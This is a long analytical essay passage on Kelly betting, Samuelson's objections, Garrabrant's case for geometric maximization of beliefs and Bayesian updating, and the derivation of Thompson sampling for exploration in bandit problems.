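Suppose instead that she stakes the same fraction f in every round. After W wins and L losses, her wealth has been through W multiplications by 1 + f and L multiplications by 1 − f. The order doesn't matter. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches 60% as the rounds go on, so the average logarithmic growth per round approaches

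0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

We have already maximized this expression for a single bet, and the answer is again 20%. In the long run, her wealth grows by about 2% a round and doubles roughly every 34 rounds. The title of Kelly's paper refers to a link with information theory. The gambler's best growth rate, measured in doublings per round, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. A wire that is right 60% of the time transmits about 0.029 bits per round, so her wealth grows by a factor of 2 to the power 0.029, or about 1.02, each round.

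Betting too much is dangerous even when every bet is favourable. For this coin, a bettor who always stakes more than about 39% of her wealth will almost surely see it shrink towards zero. If she stakes half each time, her expected wealth rises by 10% a round, but in the long run her actual wealth falls by about 3.3% a round.

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet fixed fractions. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), allowed strategies that vary the stakes based on past results. He proved that any other strategy has probability zero of making its bettor infinitely rich relative to the Kelly bettor. A strategy that doesn't eventually come close to Kelly's falls infinitely far behind. Kelly betting also has the shortest expected time to reach a sufficiently large target.

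### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted these results but rejected the advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, Samuelson (2011) concedes that the probability of a Kelly bettor beating him approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. But he argues that he has his own tastes for risk, and a strategy that is likely to finish ahead may not satisfy them.

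A woman whose utility is the square root of her wealth is less cautious than someone with logarithmic utility. Her expected utility is highest if she stakes about 38.5% of her wealth each time, however many rounds remain. The table compares her policy with Kelly's over 100 rounds, starting with $100.

| | Staking 20% (Kelly) | Staking 38.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Final wealth if 60 tosses land heads | $749 | $111 |
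| Sure amount she values equally | $1,979 | $5,050 |

The Kelly bettor finishes ahead about four times in five, and almost always if the betting goes on long enough. Yet the woman is right, given what she values, to prefer her own policy, because its rare successes are so large. More rounds strengthen her preference, since the guaranteed amount she would value as much as the bets grows by 4% a round under her policy and by about 3% under Kelly's.

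*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) generalizes the example to investors whose aversion to risk, relative to their wealth, is the same at every level of wealth. Over a long horizon, such an investor chooses the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of frequencies. The woman bets as a Kelly bettor would if about 69% of tosses landed heads. Her policy is designed for runs with about that many heads, although the chance of at least 70 heads in 100 tosses is about one in forty, and the chance of at least 700 in 1,000 is less than one in a billion. More cautious investors prepare for improbably bad luck instead. Eden and colleagues also prove that an investor of this kind wouldn't give up even a tiny fraction of her long-run growth rate to learn the true frequencies in advance. They don't take sides on whether this is a reason to distrust expected utility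 over long horizons, as some people will conclude.

Samuelson also insisted that a long run of good bets can still end badly. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly investing but agrees with him on this. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a Kelly bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was $17,269 and 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the initial wealth, but the worst run ended with $18.

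Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz, the economist who developed portfolio theory. Markowitz thinks it's fair to say that the Kelly investor does better in the long run, because with probability one that investor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead forever. But he adds that it doesn't follow that someone with a finite life and bills to pay should invest this way.

Kelly had conceded something similar in 1956, when he wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. I think this settles the narrower dispute in Samuelson's favour. The growth argument is a good reason for Kelly betting if you care about the typical outcome, but not if you value every dollar equally and maximize expected utility, because then staking everything is best over any fixed number of rounds.

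### Do merely possible selves have a claim?

Garrabrant calls the argument from repeated bets "very good", but his own argument is based on fairness between a bettor's possible selves, and it applies even to someone who will only ever make one bet.

One of Kelly's examples shows the difference. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. Kelly says he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because his gains add up instead of multiplying. With the 60% coin, he should put the dollar on heads every week. But if each week's dollar belongs to that week's two possible selves, they will stake only 20 cents on heads.

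That answer depends on which selves we count. Suppose the parties are instead the gambler's possible selves after 50 weeks, each holding the money from all 50 weeks. Wins and losses largely offset each other, so most of these selves end up fairly close to the average. If they had to agree on a fixed weekly stake, they would choose almost the whole dollar. When the gambler reinvests, the choice of selves doesn't change the best bet. The logarithm of his final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of each round's growth, so the same 20% is best for the selves in each round and for the selves at the end. Garrabrant treats each new toss as creating new selves, but a gambler who can't reinvest needs some reason to count them that way.

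A more basic worry is that only one of the selves will ever exist. In Garrabrant's example, the coin has already landed, but the bettor hasn't opened her eyes. If it landed heads, she will have $120 when she could have had $200. She will have given up $80 to protect a self who never existed. By contrast, when we divide resources between people, whoever gets nothing is a real person who has to live with it. Rawls complained that utilitarians treat many people as one, balancing one person's losses against another's gains in a way that makes sense only within a single life. Garrabrant does the reverse, applying the rules for separate people within a single life.

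Maximizing expected wealth already counts tails-self's interests, with a weight of 40%, but heads-self's potential gain outweighs them. So it isn't enough to reply that the bettor can't dismiss either self because she has to choose before she knows which one is real. To conclude that tails-self should own 40% of the money, we also need to assume that a gain to one self can't make up for a loss to the other.

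Garrabrant's comparison with utility monsters such as Cookie Monster comes closest to giving a reason. If you keep maximizing expected wealth, all the money ends up in one world, whose probability keeps shrinking. He says that would be fine if you could send some of it to the other worlds, but you can't, so you end up broke with probability one. In a single bet, though, heads-self is more probable than tails-self. It matters that she can't share her winnings only if tails-self already has a claim to some of them.

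Our intuitions about this are hard to test because most of us need our first $100 more than our second. We can try to remove that influence by supposing the bettor will give all the money to a large charity, which can do as much good with one dollar as with the next. Staking everything gives the charity $120 on average, while the Kelly stake gives it $104. I find it hard to see why the people the charity helps should lose $16 in expectation so that the donor can be fair to her possible selves. Someone who still prefers the Kelly stake may share Garrabrant's view that the selves have claims of their own. She might also prefer it because she doubts her estimate of the odds or expects to face many more bets.

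In a comment, Garrabrant said he meant Kelly betting more as an analogy about putting all your eggs in one basket, so he may not have intended the argument as literal advice about gambling.

### What if utility is already logarithmic?

Some people defend Kelly betting by saying their utility is logarithmic in money. If it is, they already maximize expected log wealth when they maximize expected utility. But the selves in Garrabrant's argument bargain over utility, so under that argument these people should maximize the expected logarithm of their utility, which is the expected logarithm of the logarithm of their wealth.

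Garrabrant adds a dollar to wealth, making utility ln(1 + wealth), so that having no money gives a utility of zero rather than minus infinity. With $100 and the 60% coin at even odds, a bettor who maximizes expected utility stakes $20.20. If her selves bargain, she stakes about $16.67. The difference is proportionally larger for poorer bettors. Someone with $1 would stake 40 cents to maximize expected utility, but about 16 cents after bargaining.

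The argument from repeated bets doesn't support the second logarithm. Garrabrant points out that after enough bets, you will almost certainly wish you had maximized expected log wealth, whatever your utility function. (Samuelson would reply that wishing this after seeing how the bets turned out doesn't necessarily make your policy a mistake.) The two arguments for Kelly betting therefore lead to the same bets when utility is linear in money, but to different bets when it's logarithmic.

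Garrabrant also denies that anyone's utility is logarithmic, because he thinks utilities are bounded. If they weren't, and every mixture of outcomes counted as a lottery, we could construct a lottery with infinite expected utility, which would violate the continuity axiom. One reader replied that the universe is finite, so the logarithm of any fortune we could have is fairly small, and it's hard to see how we could tell a bounded utility from a logarithmic one. That seems right for this puzzle, since a utility function that is logarithmic up to a trillion dollars and flat after that would give almost the same stakes for ordinary bets.

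Garrabrant calls the double logarithm "not entirely crazy", but he isn't sure he endorses it. He would have to give up the neat way Kelly bettors' stakes combine, which he values for its connection with Bayesian updating. He also doesn't know how to check whether his preferences really are logarithmic, since he might only think so because he has Kelly betting intuitions "hard coded" into him. In that case, applying a second logarithm would count the same caution twice. People might turn down large gambles because money matters less to them as they get richer, or because they want to be fair to their possible selves, and both motives can lead to the same choices between bets of money.

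## In what sense is Bayesian updating a geometric maximization?

A believer divides probability among the ways the world might be, much as a bettor divides money among possible outcomes. Her probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more to one possibility leaves less for the others. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing this division when she learns that something is true. She drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and multiplies the remaining probabilities by the factor that makes them add up to 1 again. Geometrically maximizing the probability she gives to the true world produces the same result, though Garrabrant qualifies this example with "arguably" in his list.

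### Scoring beliefs by their logarithm

Suppose a woman has lost her keys. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the kitchen, 0.3 to the bedroom and 0.2 to the car, and we can treat these as three possible worlds. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the world that turns out to be real. If the keys are in the kitchen, she scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and if they are in the car, she scores about −1.61. The best possible score is zero, and she would score negative infinity if she had given the real world a probability of zero.

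Her expected score is the logarithm of a geometric expectation, so the beliefs with the best expected score also geometrically maximize the probability of the true world. Write P₀ for her present beliefs and P for any beliefs she might adopt instead. We can prove that P₀ itself is best, using the fact that a geometric expectation never exceeds the arithmetic one:

1. If we draw the world w from P₀, the arithmetic expectation of the ratio P(w)/P₀(w) is the sum of P₀(w) × P(w)/P₀(w). This is just the sum of P(w), which is at most 1.
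2. The geometric expectation of the ratio is therefore at most 1 too.
3. The geometric expectation of a ratio is the ratio of the geometric expectations, so G[P] ≤ G[P₀]. The two are equal only if the ratio is the same in every world, which means that P = P₀.

So if she has learned nothing, she should keep her current beliefs. Garrabrant admits to feeling silly about recommending something so obvious in such a complicated way.

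To maximize the arithmetic expectation, 0.5P(kitchen) + 0.3P(bedroom) + 0.2P(car), she would have to give the kitchen a probability of 1. She would become certain of the most likely world without having looked anywhere. Which world is most likely also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she splits "kitchen" into "on the kitchen table" and "in a kitchen drawer", with a probability of 0.25 each. The bedroom, at 0.3, is now the most likely world, so she becomes certain of the bedroom instead. A geometric maximizer gives the table and the drawer 0.25 each, so the kitchen still has 0.5 in total. Garrabrant calls this property gerrymander resistance, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to change who wins.

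Objectives other than a product also have this property. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which penalizes squared errors. A woman who wanted the best expected Brier score would therefore also keep her prior, however finely she divided the kitchen.

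With at least three worlds, the logarithm is the only smooth score that makes honest reporting optimal and depends only on the probability she gave to the true world, not on how she spread the rest. To see why, suppose the score is a smooth function f of that one probability. At an honest report, moving a tiny amount of probability from one world to another must leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). With at least three worlds, this has to hold for any two probabilities that add up to less than 1. So x f′(x) must be the same for every x, which makes f a logarithm, up to a choice of unit and an added constant.

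### Deriving the update

Now she searches the car and finds no keys. Her new beliefs should give the set X = {kitchen, bedroom} a probability of 1. But if she adds that requirement and geometrically maximizes as before, all the permitted choices of P tie. The car has a weight of 0.2 in the product, and every permitted P gives it a probability of zero, so every permitted P has a geometric expectation of zero.

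Garrabrant gets round this by approaching certainty gradually. Suppose she must give X a probability of 1 − ε, leaving ε for the car. The objective is

0.5 ln P(kitchen) + 0.3 ln P(bedroom) + 0.2 ln ε

She cannot change the last term. She divides the remaining 1 − ε between two worlds with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the best division is in proportion to the weights. The kitchen gets (1 − ε) × 0.5/0.8 and the bedroom gets (1 − ε) × 0.3/0.8. As ε shrinks to zero, these approach 0.625 and 0.375, the answers from Bayes' rule. The same steps work for any number of worlds and give P(w) = P₀(w)/P₀(X) for every world in X.

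The car's 0.2 has gone to the other two worlds in the ratio 5 to 3. She could have shared it equally, which would have given 0.6 and 0.4. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) discuss a rule of this kind, which minimizes the squared distance between old and new beliefs, and report a damaging case against it. Someone is nearly sure that the car behind a door is red and, separately, nearly sure that ghosts don't exist. She then glimpses the car and becomes confident that it isn't red. The rule adds the same large amount to both worlds without a red car, one with ghosts and one without, so she ends up thinking that ghosts are about as likely as not.

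Multiplying the probabilities of both worlds by the same factor would not have changed her opinion of ghosts. Garrabrant's own reason for multiplying is that the size of a change in probability should be judged by ratio. He says that lowering the probability of the true world from 0.11 to 0.01 is much worse than lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8. The first change lowers the logarithmic score by about 2.4 and the second by about 0.12.

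### The two directions of relative entropy

Statisticians had long derived Bayes' rule from a similar maximization. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and it isn't symmetric. It is the sum of P(w) ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) when weighted by the new beliefs P, and the sum of P₀(w) ln(P₀(w)/P(w)) when weighted by the prior P₀. Because the prior is fixed, minimizing the second sum is the same as maximizing the geometric expectation of P(w) under the prior.

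The better-known derivation uses the first sum. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) obtains Bayes' rule this way and credits Williams with doing so first. This derivation needs no limit, because a world with a new probability of zero adds nothing to the sum. When the prior provides the weights, the same world makes the sum infinite, which is equivalent to the zero product.

The two directions agree whenever the evidence fixes the probability of an event, even at a value below 1. If she glances into the car and ends up 90% sure that the keys aren't there, both directions give 0.5625 for the kitchen, 0.3375 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the car. This update follows Jeffrey's rule, which *Entropic Inference* (2010) derives from relative entropy as a generalization of Bayes' rule. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves that separately rescaling the probabilities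 inside and outside the event minimizes the first sum.

The two choices of weights give different updates when the evidence fixes the average of a quantity x that takes three or more values. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (2007) shows that using the new beliefs as weights multiplies each world's prior probability by a factor exponential in x. Using the prior as weights instead divides it by a linear expression, a + bx. An event is the special case where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both formulas then reduce to one factor for the worlds inside the event and another for those outside. The evidence determines both factors, so the two choices give the same update.

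The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem shows the difference. Judy, a soldier, has landed near the centre of a territory with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half has a Second Company area and a Headquarters area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Then she hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area.

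| | Red, Second Company | Red, Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Minimizing with the new beliefs as weights | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Minimizing with the prior as weights | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The message only describes what holds if she is in Red territory, so it's odd that the usual method makes Blue more likely. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, take this as a reason to distrust the method, and get the intuitive answer with plain conditioning. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case. Geometric maximization leaves Blue at one half on its own. Eva and colleagues don't think intuition can settle which measure of distance is right, but they favour the same direction as Garrabrant because they think it best serves an agent who wants accurate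 beliefs.

The drawback of the intuitive answer is that it jumps when near-certainty becomes certainty. If the radio operator had given odds of 100 to 1, or a million to 1, the geometric answer for Red would still be one half. But if he had said that Judy, if in Red territory, was certainly in the Second Company area, he would have ruled out one quarter. Bayes' rule would then give each remaining quarter one third, so Red would drop from one half to one third. With the new beliefs as weights, Red falls smoothly towards one third as the odds rise.

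The same problem affects the derivation of Bayes' rule. We let the car's probability shrink to zero and got 0.625 for the kitchen. We could instead have shrunk the car's share of the combined probability of bedroom and car to zero, which would have left the kitchen at 0.5 and given the bedroom the other 0.5. Either way, she becomes certain that the keys aren't in the car. Garrabrant's route is the natural one for someone who has learned only about the car, but maximizing the product doesn't determine which route to take.

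### Intervening on beliefs

Garrabrant thinks the geometric formula stops being silly when we use it for more than Bayes' rule. We can impose any restriction on the new beliefs and maximize as before. His main example is the restriction that X and Y are independent, so that P(X)P(Y) = P(X and Y). Someone might impose this after finding that the processes behind X and Y never interact, or to work out what a choice X would cause, where Y is whatever normally influences that choice.

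For example, a man might assign probability 0.3 to rain and taking an umbrella, 0.1 to taking an umbrella without rain, 0.1 to rain without an umbrella, and 0.5 to neither. The chance of rain is then 40% overall and 75% if he takes the umbrella. He knows that umbrellas don't cause rain, so to evaluate the choice he wants beliefs in which rain is independent of it. Under independence, the logarithm of the objective splits into a sum for rain and a sum for the umbrella. Each is largest at the prior probability, so rain and the umbrella both stay at 40%, while the chance of rain given an umbrella falls from 75% to 40%.

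Minimizing the other relative entropy gives a worse answer here. It cuts the chance of rain to about 33%, although the man has learned nothing about the weather.

The formula also combines hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds, the beliefs that maximize the geometric expectation, first over hypotheses and then over worlds within each, are the ordinary weighted average of the distributions. Garrabrant is interested in hypotheses that each describe only part of the world, such as one about the weather and another about traffic, which have no ordinary average. He presents geometric maximization as a promising way to combine them but leaves its defence for another time.

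### Three bettors and a coin

Garrabrant also connects proportional division with Bayes' rule through a betting example. A narrator with $100 thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. His friend Kelly (an invented character, not the author of the betting rule) also has $100, but thinks the chance is only 10%. Marge has $200 and considers the two of them equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance at 35%. All three can bet on either side at even odds and use Kelly betting, so each stakes a fraction of their wealth equal to the difference between their probabilities for heads and tails.

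| | Wealth | Chance of heads | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First toss** | | | |
| Narrator | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads |
| Kelly | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails |
| **Second toss, after heads** | | | |
| Narrator | $120 | 60% | $24 on heads |
| Kelly | $20 | 10% | $16 on tails |
| Marge | $140 | 52.9% | $8 on heads |

On the first toss, the narrator and Kelly together bet a net $60 on tails, exactly what Marge bets with the same total wealth. The coin lands heads, which the narrator had considered six times as probable as Kelly had, so Marge's odds that he is right go from 1:1 to 6:1. Her new probability of heads is 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70, and she bets $8 on it. The narrator and Kelly haven't changed their beliefs, but their net bet is also $8 on heads, because he now has six times as much money as she does. If the second toss lands tails, they will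 have $96 and $36, a ratio of 8:3, which will also be Marge's odds that the narrator is right.

Garrabrant explains the match by splitting the pair's betting into a bet with each other and a joint bet against the bookmaker. If the narrator and Kelly bet only with each other, they would trade at odds implying a 35% chance of heads, and after heads they would have $171.43 and $28.57. The joint bet then loses 30% of the total, leaving them with $120 and $20. The bet with each other performs the Bayesian update, while the joint bet only changes their total money.

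He calls this property compositionality. The result is the same whether we draw a boundary around each friend or around the pair. The boundary does matter for people who maximize expected wealth. The narrator would stake $100 on heads and Kelly $100 on tails, so their bets would cancel, while Marge would stake all $200 on tails. Garrabrant suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw such boundaries, since in a majoritarian system the choice of who joins a bloc can change which side the whole bloc takes.

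The match depends on fair odds for both sides. If a winning bet paid 95 cents per dollar staked, the narrator and Kelly would together bet a net of about $61.58 on tails, while Marge would bet only $56.32. The pair could do better by first trading with each other without a fee, but then they would be acting as one bettor.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved the underlying result ten years earlier for a market of any number of Kelly bettors trading among themselves. The market price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. When an event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probability she gave it to its price. This is Bayes' rule with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. In one simulation, 100 bettors with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs traded on an event that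 occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds. After those rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the distribution a single Bayesian would have reached from the same record.

Their paper also contains a guarantee that doesn't assume any bettor is right. Over any sequence of events, even one picked by an adversary, the total logarithmic penalty on the market's forecasts exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. For 100 equally rich bettors, this is about 4.6, however long the market runs. The bound holds because a larger gap would imply that the best bettor's share of the wealth had grown beyond 100%.

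### Half-Kelly betting

Many gamblers find Kelly betting too risky and stake half as much. Garrabrant interprets this as deference to the market. Suppose a gambler with $100 puts the chance of heads at 60% and the market puts it at 50%. If he thinks each is equally likely to be right, he averages them to 55%, and his Kelly stake at even odds falls from $20 to $10. The stake is also $10 if he splits his money equally between two people, one who makes the Kelly bet on his 60% estimate and one who agrees with the market and doesn't bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove more generally that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as full Kelly betting on a belief that gives weight λ to one's own view and the rest to the market's.

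The two policies differ after the first toss. If it lands heads, the half that bets has $60 and the half that doesn't still has $50. An ordinary Bayesian would now trust his own view a little more and stake 20% of the $60, or $12. The half-Kelly bettor stakes 10% of his whole $110, or $11. In effect he moves $5 from the half that won to the half that sat out, so that both have $55. He evens out the two halves in this way after every round. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, a Bayesian who began with equal trust in both views would give his own a weight of about 88%, while the half-Kelly bettor would still give it 50%.

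Half-Kelly betting isn't Bayesian, as Garrabrant knows. He defends it by saying that he doesn't fully trust his own reasoning, including his ability to update, so he gives the market's opinion extra weight even when his own record is better. That makes sense for someone whose record could mislead him, but a whole market of such people learns less well. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile long after the frequency of the event had settled. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which the weight of each past round fell by 4% with every new round.

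### A justification or a restatement?

For ordinary evidence, the geometric derivation mostly restates Bayes' rule. It weights every world by its prior probability and scores beliefs with a logarithm, which is why the remaining worlds keep their probability ratios. If we impose the same restriction, P(X) = 1, but maximize the expected Brier score, the woman with the lost keys ends up at 0.6 and 0.4. The derivation doesn't show that this is wrong. Someone who already thinks she should end up at 0.625 and 0.375 has a reason to choose the logarithm, but they are then using Bayes' rule to justify the logarithm rather than the reverse.

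Other derivations have the same weakness. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) presents Bayes' rule as the optimal way to process information "for the chosen information measures". The proof is just the observation that the information any other rule loses equals the relative entropy of that rule's answer from the Bayesian answer.

The requirement that only the probability of the truth should count singles out the logarithm, and is a better reason for choosing it. But it doesn't explain why the woman should still give the car a weight of 0.2 after searching it. That weight made the product zero and forced us to take a limit.

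We can avoid the problem by having her plan, before she searches the car, what she will believe if she doesn't find the keys there. If they are in the car, she will find them, and this part of the plan won't matter. So only the kitchen and the bedroom count, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The logarithmic score then gives probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 without taking a limit, and the Brier score now gives the same result. As Waghmare and Ziegel set out, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when conditional probabilities are the uniquely best plan. This is an argument for Bayes' rule, at least for someone who accepts that her beliefs should be accurate as judged by her prior, and it doesn't require a geometric average.

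That weakens Garrabrant's use of the example. He points out that nobody recommends arithmetically maximizing the probability of the true world, although people do recommend arithmetically maximizing wealth or average utility. But the right answer for a believer with no new evidence is her prior, so we can reject the arithmetic rule for giving a different one. The bettor with the 60% coin has no such answer to check the rule against, because the dispute is about whether she should end up with $120 or $80, or with $200 or nothing.

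## Why does averaging geometrically over hypotheses lead to random exploration?

Thompson sampling is a way to choose actions while learning which ones work. The agent takes each action with a probability equal to its current credence that the action is the best one. Garrabrant derives this method by averaging geometrically over hypotheses. We had no independent answer to check the geometric rule against for the bettor with the 60% coin, but we can at least check whether a learning agent ends up choosing well.

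### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose a doctor has two treatments for an illness. The first has cured three of four patients, and nobody has tried the second. She may never find out that the second is better if she always uses the first, but trying the second might mean giving a patient the worse treatment.

This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). On each turn, a player pulls one of several arms with unknown average payoffs and sees only what that arm pays. The player exploits by pulling the arm that looks best, and explores by pulling another to learn about it. Researchers judge a method by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns on average than always pulling the best arm would.

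*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) traces the method to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who wanted medical trials to treat patients well while finding out which treatment was best. The method stayed obscure until about 2010, when several studies reported that it performed well in practice. Firms have since used it for advertising, recommendations and website design.

Suppose the doctor began by thinking that every cure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely for each treatment. She now expects the first treatment to cure two thirds of patients and the second to cure half. The second has a one in three chance of having the higher cure rate, so under Thompson sampling she uses it on the next patient with probability 1/3. If she uses it and the patient recovers, that probability rises to about 52%. If the patient doesn't recover, it falls to about 14%. She can follow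 this rule without calculating the probabilities by drawing one cure rate for each treatment at random from her current beliefs and using the treatment with the higher draw.

### Three ways to choose an action

In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant imagines an agent that chooses an action every day and cares only about that day's reward. It has several hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis h has a favourite action m(h), the one with the highest expected reward if h is true. The agent chooses a probability p(a) for each action a. Garrabrant compares three procedures:

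1. **Expected reward.** Choose p to maximize the expected reward E[r], averaging over hypotheses, actions and whatever chance remains within each hypothesis.
2. **Plurality.** Choose p to maximize E[p(m(h))], the probability that the agent's action is the favourite of a randomly drawn hypothesis.
3. **Thompson sampling.** Choose p to maximize G[p(m(h))], which is the same formula with a geometric expectation over hypotheses.

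Garrabrant calls the first procedure "AIXI", after a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. Hutter's agent also plans ahead and starts from a particular prior over all computable environments.

The three procedures can all disagree. Here are three hypotheses with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the reward that each predicts for three actions:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C |
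|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.365 | 0.585 | 0.375 |

Action B has the highest expected reward, so the first procedure always chooses it. Plurality always chooses A, the best action under the hypothesis with the most weight. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.45, B with 0.35 and C with 0.20.

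Let q(a) be the total weight of the hypotheses whose favourite is a. The geometric objective is the product of p(a)^q(a) over all actions. The probabilities p(a) must add up to 1, so the best division is again in proportion to the weights, p(a) = q(a). In the example, this gives an objective of about 0.350. Choosing each action a third of the time gives 0.333, and always choosing A gives zero, because the favourites of the other two hypotheses then have probability zero.

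Garrabrant notes that the usual descriptions of Thompson sampling don't mention a geometric expectation. But maximizing the product amounts to minimizing a relative entropy, as it does with beliefs, and *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) had already derived a rule that matches actions to probabilities by minimizing one.

Plurality and Thompson sampling both ignore how much reward is at stake. Garrabrant considers this an advantage against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines a decision. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million gets one millionth of the vote, however large the reward it predicts. The drawback is lower immediate reward. In the example, Thompson sampling earns 0.444 on average according to the agent's own beliefs, while always choosing B earns 0.585.

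Both procedures also depend on what counts as one hypothesis. If we merge the second and third hypotheses into one with a weight of 0.55, its favourite is B. The expected rewards stay the same, but plurality switches from A to B, and Thompson sampling never chooses C.

### The wolves

Suppose that every day the agent can take a road, which pays 0.5, or a forest path, which really pays 0.6. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the truth and 0.6 to a hypothesis that differs only in that wolves eat anyone who takes the path, for a reward of zero. The path has an expected reward of only 0.24, so the agent takes the road under the first procedure. It also takes the road under plurality, because the wolves hypothesis has most of the weight. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the road, so nothing the agent sees there can change their weights, and it takes the road forever.

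A common remedy is to act at random with a small probability ε. If ε stays at 10%, the agent soon learns that there are no wolves, but with two actions it keeps taking the worse one 5% of the time. We could let ε shrink, for example to 1/t on day t, but Garrabrant points out that the wolves might only come out on days that are powers of 2. There is about a 29% chance that the agent never explores on any of those days (starting from day 2). In that case, it never refutes the hypothesis and always takes the road on those days, which might be the only ones that matter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the same point about 1/t exploration, and add that the agent can still miss rarer events if ε shrinks more slowly.

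Under Thompson sampling, the agent takes the path with probability 0.4 on each day when the best action depends on which hypothesis is true. After ten such days, there is a 0.6% chance that it hasn't tried the path. Once it tries the path, it sees that there are no wolves and gives up the hypothesis that there are. On days when the same action is best under every hypothesis, it doesn't explore.

Garrabrant sketches why this works more generally. Whenever the agent takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that overestimated its value lose weight, on average, relative to the true hypothesis. If the best action is always better by at least some fixed amount, each wrong action lowers their relative weight by at least some minimum amount on average. A hypothesis that gets the best action wrong infinitely often therefore ends up with no weight relative to the true one. He concludes that the probability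 of taking the right action converges to 1, so the share of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero. The argument requires the true hypothesis to start with some weight.

Caring about the future would give the agent in the wolves problem a reason to test the path, but planning ahead doesn't always lead to enough exploration. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" for the real AIXI. The prior assigns high probability to an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from some chosen policy. AIXI then follows that policy, however bad it is, unless it expects almost no reward from it. The environment behaves normally as long as AIXI conforms, so the environment's posterior probability never falls. The same thing happens in simple bandit problems. Qu and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Rothschild that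 a player who maximizes discounted reward will eventually settle on one arm, which may be the wrong one.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves something close to Garrabrant's claim. Its agent considers a countable set of environments that includes the true one. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In expectation, the gap between how well the agent will do and the best it could do from its current position shrinks to zero, though the theorem doesn't give a rate.

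The agent can still make infinitely many mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, one action gives a steady reward and another starts a detour that is worth taking only after some unknown date. The agent has a hypothesis for every possible date. Each test rules out the dates up to then, but new dates keep passing, so the agent has to keep testing. The tests become rarer, but each one loses about the same amount of reward. The example only works if the agent commits to a plan of at least two steps. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing the hypothesis at every step would rule out such failures, given strong assumptions about discounting. Garrabrant's agent does redraw every day, so the counterexample doesn't refute his sketch, though their theorem doesn't quite prove it.

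For ordinary bandits, the results are more precise. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states that the regret of the doctor's version of Thompson sampling, with K arms and T rounds, is at most of order √(KT ln T). Qu and colleagues show that the average regret over the player's prior grows no faster than √T, the best possible rate in the worst case. Under either bound, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *MINTS* (2026) proves that a variant of the method pulls an inferior arm a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If that arm's average reward is 0.1 below the best arm's, the main term in the bound quadruples between a thousand rounds and a million.

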